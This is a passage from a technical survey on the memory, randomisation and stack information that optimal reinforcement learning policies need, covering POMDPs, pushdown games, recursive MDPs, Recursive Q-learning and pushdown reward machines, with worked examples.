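The ω-regular objectives are a large class that always has such a structure. An objective is ω-regular if a finite automaton that reads the labels of an infinite run can determine whether the run succeeds. This automaton can be deterministic, with a parity condition. If the agent uses it as memory, the objective becomes a parity objective in the product of the MDP and the automaton, and memoryless policies are enough for parity objectives in finite MDPs. For weak parity, where memoryless policies were not enough in the coin-flip example, the agent only needs to remember the highest priority so far.

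Bouyer, Randour and Vandenhove proved that finite chromatic memory is enough for a winning condition in all infinite games without chance if and only if the condition is ω-regular. The new direction of the proof, "only if", takes a memory structure that is enough for the condition and builds from it a parity automaton that recognises the condition. The long-run average objective is not ω-regular, since it needs infinite memory on some infinite graphs, though it needs none on finite ones. The theorem does not carry over to infinite MDPs, where even Büchi objectives can need a step counter and one bit of memory.

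### Scores other than expected reward

*Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) studies an agent that makes k attempts at the same task and receives the score of its best attempt. Researchers often evaluate language models this way on code generation and theorem proving.

In their example, the agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one. Suppose the safe action scores 1/2 with probability 0.9, the risky one scores 1 with probability 1/4, and both otherwise score 0. The agent has two attempts, and only the better score counts. If its policy can depend only on the state, the step and the number of the attempt, it does best by using each action once, for an expected score of 1/4 + 3/4 × 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.5875. An agent that remembers the first attempt can start with the safe action, then switch to the risky one if it succeeded and repeat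 the safe one if it failed. The expected score is then 5/8 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, which gives 0.9 × 5/8 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.6075 overall. The risky action is better only after a success, because the agent then keeps its 1/2 even if the risky action fails.

The difference can be larger. For every k of at least 2, Poiani and colleagues construct an MDP in which the best policy with memory earns at least 1.24 times as much as the best policy without memory, minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/k.

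Besides the state, the step and the number of the attempt, the agent needs only the best return from earlier attempts and the running return of the current one, not its whole history. A policy that depends only on these is memoryless in an MDP with a larger state. Poiani and colleagues proved that neither return can be left out. In their construction, each attempt starts with a random bonus of 0 or 1, and then the agent chooses between a small sure gain and a larger uncertain one. The agent needs the running return to know how good this attempt already is, and the best earlier return to know how much it would lose by failing.

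Adding these numbers to the state makes the policy memoryless, but its table can still be very large. If step h offers a choice between a reward of 0 and one of 2⁻ʰ, there are 2ᴴ possible returns after H steps, and the table needs rows for all of them. Poiani and colleagues proved that exact planning is computationally hard by reducing from the problem of deciding whether some subset of given integers has a given sum. Approximate planning is easy, because rounding the rewards to a grid of spacing κ lowers the value by at most 2κH and leaves only about H/κ possible returns.

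Optimising a measure of risk usually requires a similar addition. If the agent maximises the expected value of some function of its total reward, the running total matters because it determines how much another unit is worth. Exponential utility is an exception. If G is the reward so far and X is the reward to come, the utility −exp(−λ(G + X)) equals exp(−λG) times −exp(−λX). The reward so far therefore multiplies the value of every option by the same positive factor and does not affect the choice. With a fixed number of undiscounted steps, the agent needs to know only the state and the time.

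Conditional value at risk is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For a total reward X, it equals the maximum over b of b − E[max(b − X, 0)]/α. Once b is fixed, the agent is maximising the expected value of a function of X, as in the general case, so it can act optimally using only the state, the time and the running total of reward.

### Hidden states

Suppose two states look the same to the agent but need opposite actions. The right action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong one gives −1 and leaves it in place. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent knows where it starts. If it always repeats the action that is right at the start, it gets 1 once and then −1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 1 − 9 = −8. Always repeating the other action gives −10. Choosing with a fair coin at each step gives 0 on average, and the best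 biased coin gives about 0.03. An agent with one bit of memory can alternate between the actions, which is right every time and gives 10.

Alternating works well even if the agent does not know where it starts. If the first action is wrong, the state stays the same, so the second action and all later ones are right. The return is then −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.

In general, an agent in a POMDP can summarise its history as a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states. Let q(s′, o | s, a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ and produces signal o. By Bayes' rule, after taking action a and seeing o, an agent with belief b gives each state s′ a new probability proportional to Σ b(s) q(s′, o | s, a), where the sum runs over all states s. The beliefs are the states of an ordinary MDP, and the Bellman argument applies to it when rewards are discounted, so some pure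 policy that depends only on the current belief is optimal.

A belief is a list of real numbers, however, and a computer with fixed memory may not be able to track it exactly. A finite-state controller is a Mealy machine that reads signals instead of states, and in some problems no such controller is optimal. Suppose a hidden coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side with probability 0.6. The agent sees one toss per step and earns 1 whenever it names the favoured side, but it isn't told when it has earned this reward. The only optimal policy is to name the side that has come up more often, with either choice being optimal in a tie. This requires counting a lead that can grow without limit, as in the example of the ringing bell in the corridor.

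A controller with 2n memory states can come close by moving up one state for heads and down one for tails, and staying put when a move would take it past either end. In the long run it names the wrong side a fraction 1/(1 + 1.5ⁿ) of the time, which is under 2% for 20 states.

What finite-state controllers can achieve in general depends on the objective.

| Objective in a POMDP | Finite memory |
|---|---|
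| Expected discounted reward | Always ε-optimal |
| Long-run average reward | Always ε-optimal, but no computable bound on the size |
| Parity | Can succeed with probability 0 when infinite memory succeeds with probability 1 |

With discounted rewards, the agent can ignore everything after a fixed number of steps and lose at most ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, 44 steps are enough, because all later rewards together are worth less than 0.1. With two possible signals, a controller that stores the full record of signals for 44 decisions needs up to 2⁴⁴ − 1 (about 18 trillion) memory states, but much smaller controllers often do as well.

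Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019) proved the result for the long-run average in *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives*. With high probability, the agent can steer its belief close to one from which some policy's average reward settles to a limit that depends only on the true state at that point. They group the possible states by this limit and track, for each group, which states the agent could be in now if it had started from that group. There are only finitely many combinations of these sets. In the simplest case, where the agent receives no signals, it chooses each long block of actions based only on the current combination, so its actions eventually repeat in a cycle.

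Remembering only the last k signals and actions, called finite recall, is not always enough. Suppose the agent sees one of two colours once, at the start, and must name it whenever a question arrives. Questions arrive at random times, and pressing any button other than "wait" between questions ends all rewards. Eventually a gap between questions lasts longer than k steps, and from then on the agent can only guess. One bit of memory, used to store the colour, would avoid this. Chatterjee and colleagues showed that finite recall can fail in this way in general POMDPs, but that it is enough for near-optimality when there are no signals.

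The theorem on long-run averages does not give an algorithm that computes the best value. Even approximating that value is undecidable, including when the agent receives no signals. A program can list all finite-state controllers and compute the value of each. If the best value exceeds a threshold, the program eventually finds a controller whose value also exceeds it, but if the best value is below the threshold, the search never ends. No computable function of the POMDP and ε bounds the size of the smallest ε-optimal controller, because the program could then check every controller up to that size and approximate the best value to within ε.

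Parity objectives can even require infinite memory. Suppose a machine is unready at first, and each "wait" makes it ready with probability 1/2. Pressing "go" gives priority 2 if the machine is ready and priority 3 if it is not, and then makes it unready again. Waiting gives priority 1. The agent sees neither the machine's state nor the priorities. If it waits i steps before its i-th "go", the probabilities of pressing "go" too early have a finite sum, as in the example of the agent that must keep returning home. This policy therefore succeeds with probability 1, while every finite-memory policy succeeds with probability 0.

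Chatterjee and colleagues call the contrast surprising because, when the agent sees the state, parity objectives reduce efficiently to long-run average objectives, but nobody knows an equally efficient reduction in the other direction.

### Trading memory for randomness

Randomness can sometimes replace memory. The patrolling robot can toss a coin in cell 2 instead of remembering which end it last visited, and it then visits both ends infinitely often with probability 1. In the example with two look-alike states, a coin toss raises the agent's return from −8 to 0, though one bit of memory raises it to 10. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, added randomised policies to the set that a learning algorithm searches in POMDPs. Williams and Singh (1998) justified using randomised memoryless policies on the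 practical ground that methods that estimate the hidden state need a great deal of computation.

An agent can randomise in two classical ways. A mixed policy picks a pure policy at random at the start and then follows it. A behavioural policy makes a random choice at each step. By Kuhn's theorem, the two are equally powerful if the agent remembers everything it has seen and done. To turn a mixed policy into a behavioural one, the agent considers the pure policies that agree with its history so far, and plays each action with probability equal to the fraction of their total probability that belongs to policies choosing that action. To turn a behavioural policy into a mixed one, the agent makes all its random choices in advance, one for every possible history. This generally requires choosing among infinitely many pure policies, many of which need infinite memory.

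Main and Randour (2022), in *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies*, showed that the second conversion fails when memory is finite. In an environment with one state and two actions, a and b, a policy that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin at every step gives every infinite sequence of actions probability 0. A mixture of finitely many pure policies produces only finitely many sequences here, so at least one has positive probability and the mixture cannot match the coin-tossing policy.

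A Mealy machine can randomise its initial memory state, its actions or its memory updates. Main and Randour name each class of machines with three letters, one for each of these in that order, using R for random and D for deterministic. They count two policies as equivalent if they produce the same distribution over runs against every opponent. Each class in the table can do everything the classes above it can.

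| Class | What is random | Behaviour that the classes above cannot produce |
|---|---|---|
| DDD | Nothing | |
| RDD | Initial memory | One coin toss that fixes all later choices |
| DRD | Actions | A new coin toss at every step |
| RRD | Initial memory and actions | Always some chance of playing a next, but also some chance of never playing it |
| RRR | Everything | The same uncertainty, starting afresh after each a |

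In the RRD example, the agent first tosses a hidden coin. If it lands heads, the agent plays b forever; otherwise, it chooses between a and b with equal probability at each step. After a run of b's, the chance that the next action is a shrinks towards 0 as the run gets longer. A DRD machine has finitely many memory states, so if it always has some chance of playing a, that chance stays above a fixed positive number and the machine eventually plays a with probability 1.

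A machine that randomises its updates needs only one of the other two sources of randomness, so DRR and RDR machines can do everything that RRR machines can. Removing the random initial memory requires only one extra memory state. A DDR machine, which randomises only its updates, cannot randomise its first action, but it can produce the behaviour in the last row of the table. The classification still holds when states are hidden, as long as the agent sees its own actions. Some of the differences may not matter for a particular objective. For example, mixtures of pure policies are enough for the commuter.

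How a policy randomises also affects how much memory it needs. Main and Randour construct an MDP in which the agent enters n rooms in a random order and then a final room. Their policy picks a secret number m from 1 to n at the start and remembers it using n memory states. It presses button m in room m and in the final room, and a neutral button everywhere else. A policy that behaves the same way but randomises only its actions has to remember which numbers its earlier presses have ruled out, so that it can choose among the rest in the final room. Main and Randour prove that it needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 memory states, which is more than a billion when n is 30.

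## When does a policy need a stack?

When a program's procedures can call one another, any number of calls can be pending at once. An agent that makes choices inside such a program acts in an MDP with infinitely many states, and its best choice may depend on which calls are pending.

### Environments with a stack

A pushdown system has a finite set of control states and a stack of symbols from a finite alphabet. The control state and the top symbol determine the possible moves. Each move sets the next control state and either removes the top symbol, leaves the stack as it is, or puts a new symbol on top. In a pushdown game, an agent chooses the moves in some control states and an opponent chooses them in the others. In a pushdown MDP, chance replaces the opponent.

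A recursive MDP represents the same kind of environment with a set of procedures. *Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a finite collection of component MDPs, each with entries, exits and boxes. A box is a call to a component, possibly the one that contains it. When a run reaches a box, the box goes onto a stack of pending calls and the run continues from an entry of the called component. When the run reaches an exit, the top box comes off the stack and the run continues in the caller, at a point that depends on the exit, so exits act as return values. In the paper's example, an agent can run a computing task whole at a cost of 8 units or split it into three subtasks. Each subtask can go to a fast server, which costs 1 unit but crashes with probability 0.4, or to a reliable one, which costs 1.5.

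For a smaller example, suppose the agent chooses between two actions whenever a procedure called *search* starts. "Return" ends the call, and "call" starts another *search* inside it. When an inner call ends, the outer one tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent wins a prize. If it lands tails, the outer call ends too. The agent loses if the outermost call ends without a prize.

As a pushdown system, *search* needs one control state and three stack symbols: X for a call in which the agent has to choose, A for a pending coin toss and D for the prize. With the top of the stack on the left, "call" turns X into XA, "return" removes X, and a toss either turns A into D or removes it. The agent can face the configurations X, XA, XAA and so on, so a memoryless policy's table is infinite, as in one-counter MDPs. The question is then whether some good policy has a finite description. If no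 procedure can call itself, even indirectly, the stack has a maximum height and the environment is a finite MDP.

An objective can also add a stack to a finite MDP. Hahn and colleagues describe a robot that gains one unit of charge for each step at a charging station, uses one unit for each action, and must reach a target without running out. If the battery has unlimited capacity, no finite automaton can track its charge. A recursive MDP can, by making a call for each unit gained and returning from one for each unit used.

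### Two finite descriptions

The first finite description is a pushdown policy, which has its own stack, reads the moves of the opponent or chance, and outputs the agent's moves. The second is a finite automaton that reads the environment's stack from top to bottom and then outputs an action, so the stacks on which it takes a given action form a regular set (one that a finite automaton can recognise). For example, for the policy "call until ten tosses are pending, then return", the automaton only has to count to ten. A pushdown policy takes constant time per step, whereas the second kind has to reread the stack before each action.

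*Formal Foundations for Controlled Stochastic Activity Networks* (Movaghar, 2025) studies a model of systems in which random events overlap in time. It ranks policies from memoryless and finite-memory ones up to those with a stack or a tape, and compares the classes by their associated formal languages. A stack adds matched patterns, like the rings and button presses in the corridor, and a tape adds every other pattern a computer can check. But a policy class with a richer language need not earn more reward. For example, "always go left" is still optimal in the corridor when the agent has a tape.

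### Winning a parity game

On a finite graph, an agent that can win a game with a parity objective needs no memory. Wolfgang Thomas showed that when a Turing machine defines the game, an agent may have a winning policy but no computable one, and he asked what happens for pushdown games, which lie between these two cases. Walukiewicz showed in *Pushdown processes* that an agent with a winning policy in a pushdown parity game also has a winning pushdown policy. Sebastian Seibert proved this independently.

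The proof starts from the fact that parity games have memoryless winning policies even on infinite graphs. Such a policy depends on the whole configuration, which an automaton cannot read in one step. But if a move puts a symbol z on top of a stack s, then s has no effect on the game until z is removed. Until then, the agent only needs to know in which control states it can remove z and still win. Those states can depend on the lowest priority seen since z was added, because Walukiewicz lets the lowest recurring priority decide the winner instead of the highest.

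The pushdown policy therefore keeps a copy of the game's stack. Beside each symbol, it stores one set of acceptable control states for each priority and the lowest priority seen since the symbol reached the top. From the top entry and the control state, the policy picks a move that wins the part of the game played before the top symbol comes off. Among such moves, it picks one that is best by a measure of progress, so that it cannot postpone success forever. When a new symbol goes on, the policy computes the new sets from the old ones.

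With m control states and n priorities there are 2^(mn) possible lists of sets, which is about a million for ten control states and two priorities. Walukiewicz gives an example where exponential size is unavoidable. The opponent chooses k bits and then asks the agent for the bits at two positions, one after the other. A pushdown system of size proportional to k² defines this game, but every winning pushdown policy has size of order 2ᵏ. If the policy copied the bits onto its stack, it would have to remove some of them to find the first answer, and the second question might be about those. A finite automaton that reads the game's stack before each answer leaves the bits in place and only has to count down to the right position. Describing a policy as a pushdown system instead of such an automaton can therefore make it exponentially larger.

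Walukiewicz decides who wins a pushdown game by turning it into a finite game. Whenever a symbol is pushed onto the stack, the agent announces the control states in which that symbol might be popped. The opponent then either continues play with the new symbol on the stack or jumps straight to one of the announced states. The resulting algorithm takes exponential time.

Fridman (2010), in *Formats of Winning Strategies for Six Types of Pushdown Games*, asked whether a game defined by a restricted machine always has a winning policy that the same kind of machine can run. This is true for deterministic pushdown automata in general, one-counter machines, machines that make no silent moves, and "visibly" pushdown machines, where each input letter determines whether the stack grows or shrinks. It is false for visibly one-counter machines and for blind counters, which cannot test whether they are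 at zero.

### Computing where the target is reachable

Ahmed Bouajjani, Javier Esparza and Oded Maler published a method in 1997, now called saturation, that finds every configuration from which a pushdown system can reach a regular set of targets. It starts with a finite automaton that accepts the target configurations and adds arrows to it. If a move replaces the top symbol a with the word w, and the automaton can read w from its start state and end in state q, the method adds an arrow labelled a from the start state to q. It repeats this until nothing changes, which must happen eventually because it never adds states.

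For *search*, the automaton has a start state p and an accepting state f. At first it has an arrow labelled D from p to f, and f has a loop for every symbol, so the automaton accepts the stacks with D on top. Saturation adds four arrows:

- The toss can turn A into D, so A leads from p to f.
- The toss can remove A, so A also leads from p back to p.
- "Return" removes X, so X leads from p back to p.
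- "Call" turns X into XA, and the automaton can now read XA from p to f, so X also leads from p to f.

The automaton now accepts every non-empty stack. If we record which move justified each arrow and prefer older arrows, we also get a policy that calls if no toss is pending and otherwise returns. This policy wins the prize with probability only 1/2, because saturation treats the coin as if the agent could choose how it lands. Saturation finds the configurations from which the agent can reach the target with positive probability, but it does not maximise that probability.

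Bouajjani, Esparza and Maler also handled reachability games, in which every opponent move must lead to an accepted configuration. Thierry Cachat extended saturation to Büchi games, and Matthew Hague and Luke Ong extended it to parity games.

### What changes when chance moves

Shabadi and colleagues cite the 1997 paper and a survey chapter by Arnaud Carayol and Olivier Serre, *Pushdown Games* (2026), for the existence of optimal pushdown policies. The chapter is about two-player games, where a policy either wins or doesn't. Such results carry over to pushdown MDPs only when the agent could win even with an adversary in place of chance, since the same pushdown policy then wins however chance behaves. They do not cover an agent that wins only with some probability, or one that wins with probability 1 because it can keep trying until a coin lands heads.

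Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis proved that if every component of a recursive MDP has one exit and the agent wants to maximise the probability that the program terminates, some optimal policy is stackless, meaning that it looks only at the top of the stack. *Reachability in Recursive Markov Decision Processes*, by Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, restates the result for pushdown MDPs with a single control state, which are equivalent to one-exit recursive MDPs. To empty the stack XYZ, the agent has to remove X, then Y, then Z. With one exit, how it removes X has no effect on what follows. The best probability of emptying the stack is therefore the product of the best probabilities for the three symbols, and the agent can maximise each factor separately.

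For example, suppose that at each call a procedure can either run or take a shortcut. If it runs, it returns at once with probability 1/3 and otherwise calls itself twice in a row before returning. The shortcut returns with probability 0.6 and otherwise hangs forever. The best probability v of returning satisfies

v = max{1/3 + (2/3)v², 0.6}.

This equation has two solutions, 0.6 and 1, and the correct value is the smaller one. The best policy always takes the shortcut, because always running returns with probability only 1/2. The equation for always running, v = 1/3 + (2/3)v², also gives the probability that a population dies out if each individual leaves no offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3. *Recursive Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2008), by Etessami and Yannakakis, describes this link with branching processes.

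*XPL* (2016), a paper on a logic for probabilistic systems, notes that stackless policies are no longer enough when there are two exits. Suppose a procedure called *solve* can report success or failure. A quick attempt costs 1 and fails half the time, while a careful one costs 3 and always succeeds. If failure costs the caller 1, the quick attempt is better, with an expected total of 1.5. If failure costs the caller 10, the quick attempt has an expected total of 6, so the careful one is better. The best choice therefore depends on which caller is on the stack, and a stackless policy cannot use that information.

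With several exits, there may be no optimal policy, and it is undecidable whether the agent can bring the probability of termination arbitrarily close to 1. *Qualitative Reachability in Stochastic BPA Games* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) reports that, in games with both chance and an opponent, no algorithm can distinguish a best termination probability of 1 from one below ε, for any fixed ε > 0. Hahn and colleagues proved that a similar question about expected total reward is undecidable even if every policy terminates after a finite expected number of steps. With discounting, the best value can be approximated.

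Reaching a target is harder than terminating, even with one exit. In *search*, returning with n tosses pending wins with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so a policy that calls until ten tosses are pending and then returns wins with probability 1023/1024. No policy attains the value of 1, as in the earlier infinite MDP where stopping later was always better. If the coin always lands heads, calling once and then returning is optimal, but a policy must look below the top symbol to do this. A pure stackless policy either calls forever or returns at once, so it never wins.

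The stacks from which the agent can win with probability 1 still have a simple form. Each contains a symbol from which the agent can reach the target with probability 1, and the agent can get through every symbol above that one with probability 1, either by removing the symbol or by reaching the target on the way. Brázdil and colleagues proved that these stacks form a regular set and that an algorithm can find an automaton for it in polynomial time. In a 2011 paper, they added an opponent and showed that finite automata reading the stack can run the winning policies. For thresholds strictly between 0 and 1, the set of winning stacks need not be regular.

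The phrase "optimal pushdown policies" is therefore accurate for winning pushdown games and for some objectives in one-exit MDPs, but not for pushdown MDPs in general, where an optimal policy may not exist.

### Fewest steps and best averages

Some objectives make policies more complicated even without chance, such as reaching a target in as few steps as possible against an opponent. If each configuration has finitely many successors, an optimal policy exists, according to *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games* (2019). Cachat gave an algorithm for finding one, but Carayol and Hague showed in 2018 that it can produce suboptimal policies, and they corrected the algorithm. They also found games in which optimal play takes a doubly exponential number of steps.

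Exponentially long runs are easy to construct. Suppose the stack symbols are X₀ to Xₙ, each Xᵢ with i > 0 turns into two copies of Xᵢ₋₁, and X₀ disappears. Emptying a stack that holds only Xₙ then takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 steps, which is over two billion for n = 30.

The fastest policy may also be impossible to describe with a finite automaton that reads the stack. Suppose the opponent builds a stack of Y's and Z's, and the agent then picks one of two modes for emptying it. In the first mode, removing a Y takes two steps and removing a Z takes one. The second mode swaps these times. The first mode is faster exactly when the stack has fewer Y's than Z's, and no finite automaton can make that comparison for stacks of every height. A pushdown policy can, by tracking the difference between the number of Y's and Z's on its own stack while the opponent builds the game's stack.

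Chatterjee and Velner (2012), in *The Complexity of Mean-Payoff Pushdown Games*, give an example with long-run average reward in which the agent repeatedly builds up a stack and then empties it. Adding a symbol gives a reward of −1, removing one gives +1, and turning round at the top or bottom gives −1. A trip to height i takes 2i + 2 steps and has a total reward of −2, so its average is −1/(i + 1). By climbing one step higher on each trip, the agent achieves a long-run average of 0, which is the best possible. A policy that chooses actions using only the configuration and a finite memory can make only finitely many different trips, so its average stays below 0.

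A pushdown policy can still be optimal in this example if its stack does not mirror the environment's. The policy removes a symbol from its own stack for each one it adds to the environment's. When its own stack is empty, it starts removing symbols from the environment's stack and refills its own as it does so. When the environment's stack is empty, it adds one extra symbol to its own.

Policies like these are global, meaning they may depend on the entire history. Chatterjee and Velner compare them with modular policies, which depend only on what has happened so far in the current procedure call. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether the agent can achieve a given average, and how much memory it needs.

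| | Global policies | Modular policies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | Polynomial time, infinite memory | NP-complete, no memory |
| Agent and opponent | Undecidable, infinite memory | NP-complete, no memory |

A memoryless modular policy is a finite table with one action for each point in a procedure where the agent has a choice. An algorithm can guess this table and check it in polynomial time, because once the agent's choices are fixed, only the opponent still has choices to make. Finding the best modular policy is hard even when there is no opponent and every procedure has a single exit, although global policies are easy to analyse in that case.

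Modular policies can also perform worse. A modular policy has to treat both callers of *solve* alike. If the two are equally common, its best option is to always make the careful attempt, for a penalty of 3 per call. An agent that reads the stack to see who called has an average penalty of 2.25.

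## How much of a stack or counter must a policy read?

A policy that needs a counter or a stack may use very little of the information it stores. In Randour's energy example, an agent goes round a loop until it has the N units of energy that a move requires. A Mealy machine needs N + 1 states to do this, and a program needs one counter. The action depends only on whether the count has reached N.

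A policy also doesn't have to read all of a counter or stack that belongs to the environment or the reward. It can ignore the stack, read only its top few symbols, or check only which range the counter lies in. This keeps the policy's table small, but the policy may collect less reward than one that reads everything.

### Ignoring the stack

A stackless policy, which looks only at the current point in the current procedure, can maximise the probability of termination if every procedure has one exit. Hahn and colleagues proved a similar result for expected total reward under the additional condition that the recursive MDP is proper, meaning that every policy terminates after a finite expected number of steps.

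Let x(q) be the most the agent can expect to earn from point q until the current procedure ends. At a call to a procedure with entry e, after which the caller resumes at point r,

x(call) = x(e) + x(r).

At every other point, x satisfies the undiscounted Bellman equation. The agent can maximise the two terms separately, as with termination, because whatever it does, the call ends with probability 1 and always at the same exit. The equations have exactly one solution, and the maximising actions form an optimal stackless policy.

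The best action in a procedure can depend on the caller if the procedure has two exits, as in *solve*, or if the MDP is not proper. In the second case, suppose a procedure can either return or idle forever, earning nothing either way. One caller earns 10 after the return, and another loses 10. The best policy returns if the first caller made the call and idles if the second did, which no stackless policy can do.

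We can solve Hahn and colleagues' example by hand. An agent can split a computing job into three subtasks. An interrupt routine costs 0.01, and with probability 0.3 a new interrupt arrives and two routines have to run. Its expected cost h satisfies h = 0.01 + 0.3 × 2h, so h is 0.025. On the reliable server, an interrupt arrives with probability 0.3, costing h and earning 0.2 in compensation, so a subtask's expected cost is 1.5 + 0.3 × (0.025 − 0.2) = 1.4475. A crash on the fast server restarts the subtask, so choosing that server costs at least 1 + 0.4 × 1.4475 = 1.579. The agent should therefore always use the reliable server, however many calls are pending. Splitting the job and combining the results cost 0.5 each, so the total is 1 + 3 × 1.4475 = 5.3425, compared with 8 for running the job whole. The full task also offers a paid priority upgrade, which the optimal policy never buys.

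A stackless policy can be exponentially smaller than an ordinary table even when the stack has a maximum height. Suppose procedure 1 earns 1 and returns, and each later procedure calls the previous one twice and then earns 1. The stackless policy has one entry per procedure, but Hahn and colleagues show that a finite MDP without procedures needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 states to represent procedure n.

The equations also lead to a learning algorithm called Recursive Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward for taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. After each step, it moves this estimate towards the reward it received plus the best estimate in the next state. Recursive Q-learning changes this target at calls and returns. At a call, the target is the best estimate at the entry of the called procedure plus the best estimate at the point where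 the caller resumes. At a return, the target is the immediate reward alone. Hahn and colleagues proved that Recursive Q-learning converges to the optimal values in proper single-exit recursive MDPs if the agent keeps trying every action and its learning rates shrink at a suitable pace.

If a procedure has several exits, the pending calls affect the agent's choice only through the reward it can expect after each exit. Hahn and colleagues therefore replace the stack with a list of these exit values. Adding the same amount to every exit value doesn't change the best choice, so for two exits the agent needs only the difference. In *solve*, let p be the extra cost to the caller if the procedure fails. The quick attempt costs 1 + p/2 on average and the careful one costs 3, so the agent should make the quick attempt if p is below 4. The agent can read this one number instead of a stack of any height,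 but it has to learn the number. With several exits, Hahn and colleagues proved convergence only for deterministic environments.

Experiments compared recursive Q-learning with ordinary Q-learning, which treats calls and returns like any other step, in ten runs on each of three tasks. On the cloud task, recursive Q-learning quickly found the optimal policy, while ordinary Q-learning oscillated around a worse one.

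In the second task, the agent has fallen into an infinitely deep cave and needs climbing equipment to get out. The best route to the equipment crosses traps that drop the agent a level deeper half the time, so the agent can end up at any depth. Recursive Q-learning learned this route, while ordinary Q-learning did not improve. Each level has one exit, so an optimal policy is stackless and could be stored in the table that ordinary Q-learning uses. Ordinary Q-learning probably failed because its estimate at each exit averages the future rewards of all the callers to which the agent has returned.

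The third task does need a stack. The agent must reach the centre of a 3 × 3 grid with a sequence of moves that reads the same backwards, and pushing against a wall counts as a move. A neural-network version of recursive Q-learning found an optimal policy, but a standard deep Q-network did not.

### Reading the top of the stack

The reward can also depend on a stack. A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads a label for each step, such as "found the treasure", and gives a reward that depends on its state. The policy sees both the environment's state and the machine's state, which together form the state of an ordinary MDP. Because a reward machine is finite, it cannot count without limit.

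*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) added counters. The automaton can add fixed amounts to each counter and test whether it is zero. In the paper's example, the agent visits a letter A until it turns into a B after an unpredictable number of visits, and must then visit C as many times as it visited A. With two counters, the automaton can simulate any computer program. However, the policy reads the counter values, which makes its table larger. In an episode of H steps where each counter rises by at most c per step, a counter can reach cH, so k counters multiply the size of the table by about (cH)ᵏ.

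*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses a single stack instead. A pushdown reward machine has a finite set of states and a finite stack alphabet Γ. At each step, its state, the label it reads and the top stack symbol determine the reward, its next state and the string that replaces the top symbol. It may also make silent moves, which read no label. A machine with one stack can express more tasks than a machine with one counter and fewer than a machine with two counters.

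A full policy reads the environment's state, the machine's state and the whole stack. A top-k policy reads only the top k symbols of the stack.

For example, suppose an agent must find a treasure in a maze and then return by exactly the reverse of its path. On the way out, the machine pushes each move onto its stack. On the way back, it pops one symbol per step and checks that the agent makes the opposite move. If the agent went up, up and right, the stack from top to bottom is "right, up, up", so the agent must go left, down and down. The agent only has to know where it is on the way out, and the top symbol determines its move on the way back, so a top-1 policy is optimal.

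The number of strings of at most k symbols is

1 + |Γ| + |Γ|² + … + |Γ|ᵏ = (|Γ|ᵏ⁺¹ − 1) / (|Γ| − 1),

so reading the top k symbols enlarges the policy's table by a factor of order |Γ|ᵏ. For a full policy, k is the greatest height that the stack can reach. This is nm(e + 1) in an episode of n steps, if a move pushes at most m symbols and at most e silent moves in a row push anything. The table of a full policy can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the episode. In the maze, with four symbols and twenty pushes, a top-1 policy distinguishes 5 stack contents and a full policy about 1.5 trillion. If the alphabet had only one symbol, the stack would be a counter, with 21 possible contents after at most twenty pushes.

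Two situations are k-equivalent if they have the same environment state, the same machine state and the same top k stack symbols. Varricchione and colleagues show that if k-equivalent situations always have the same optimal value and the same set of optimal actions, the best policy that reads only the top k symbols does as well as the best policy that reads the whole stack.

This condition is stricter than necessary. With discounting, it is enough that k-equivalent situations always share an optimal action, since a policy that takes this action is optimal. The maze with discounted rewards fails the stricter condition because a taller stack means a longer way back and so a lower value, even though the best move is the same. The test also takes a lot of computation. It requires solving the full problem up to some maximum stack height, so it can confirm that a small policy is enough only after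 the large one has been found.

In a task called PaintWorld, reading more symbols does help. The stack holds between one and five paint stains, and asking for i units of soap costs i/(i + 1). An agent that asks for too little has to ask again. An agent that sees the whole stack asks for the right amount, at an average cost of 0.71. An agent that sees only the top symbol does best to ask for five units every time, at a cost of 0.83. In the experiment, agents did better the more symbols they could read, and only the one that read all five was optimal.

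Replacing a stack with counters does not avoid exponential growth in the policy. A marked palindrome is a string of 0s and 1s, followed by a marker and then the same string reversed. A counting automaton that rewards exactly these sequences must be in a different configuration after each first half. If two first halves led to the same configuration, the automaton would also reward one of them followed by the marker and the reverse of the other. There are 2ᵐ first halves of length m and only finitely many automaton states, so the counters need exponentially many combinations of values, and a policy that reads them needs a row for each combination. A full policy for a pushdown machine also grows exponentially, but a stack has the advantage that the symbol needed next is always on top.

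Varricchione and colleagues used tabular Q-learning to train four agents on the maze task, two with the pushdown machine and two with counters. After each step, one of the counter agents also learned from counterfactual experience by updating its estimates for counter values other than the actual one. The table shows which agents learned the task.

| Maze | Top symbol | Whole stack | Counters | Counters, counterfactual |
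|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 10 × 10 | yes | no | no | no |
| 20 × 20 | yes | no | no | no |

The counter agents did badly partly because their automaton was slow and episodes had a time limit. The automaton stores the path as a number in base 4 and can only add fixed amounts, so recording a move can take exponentially many additions. On the letter task, where a single count is enough, the counterfactual counter agent did as well as the top-symbol agent, though its results varied more.

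In another task, agents delivered packages to a sequence of places stored on the stack. Agents trained on four deliveries with a hierarchical learning method could later make eight. A top-k policy uses the same table at any stack height, so it can carry over to longer tasks. When agents trained on eight deliveries, the hierarchical agent that read two symbols learned fastest, probably because it could plan for the next two destinations together.

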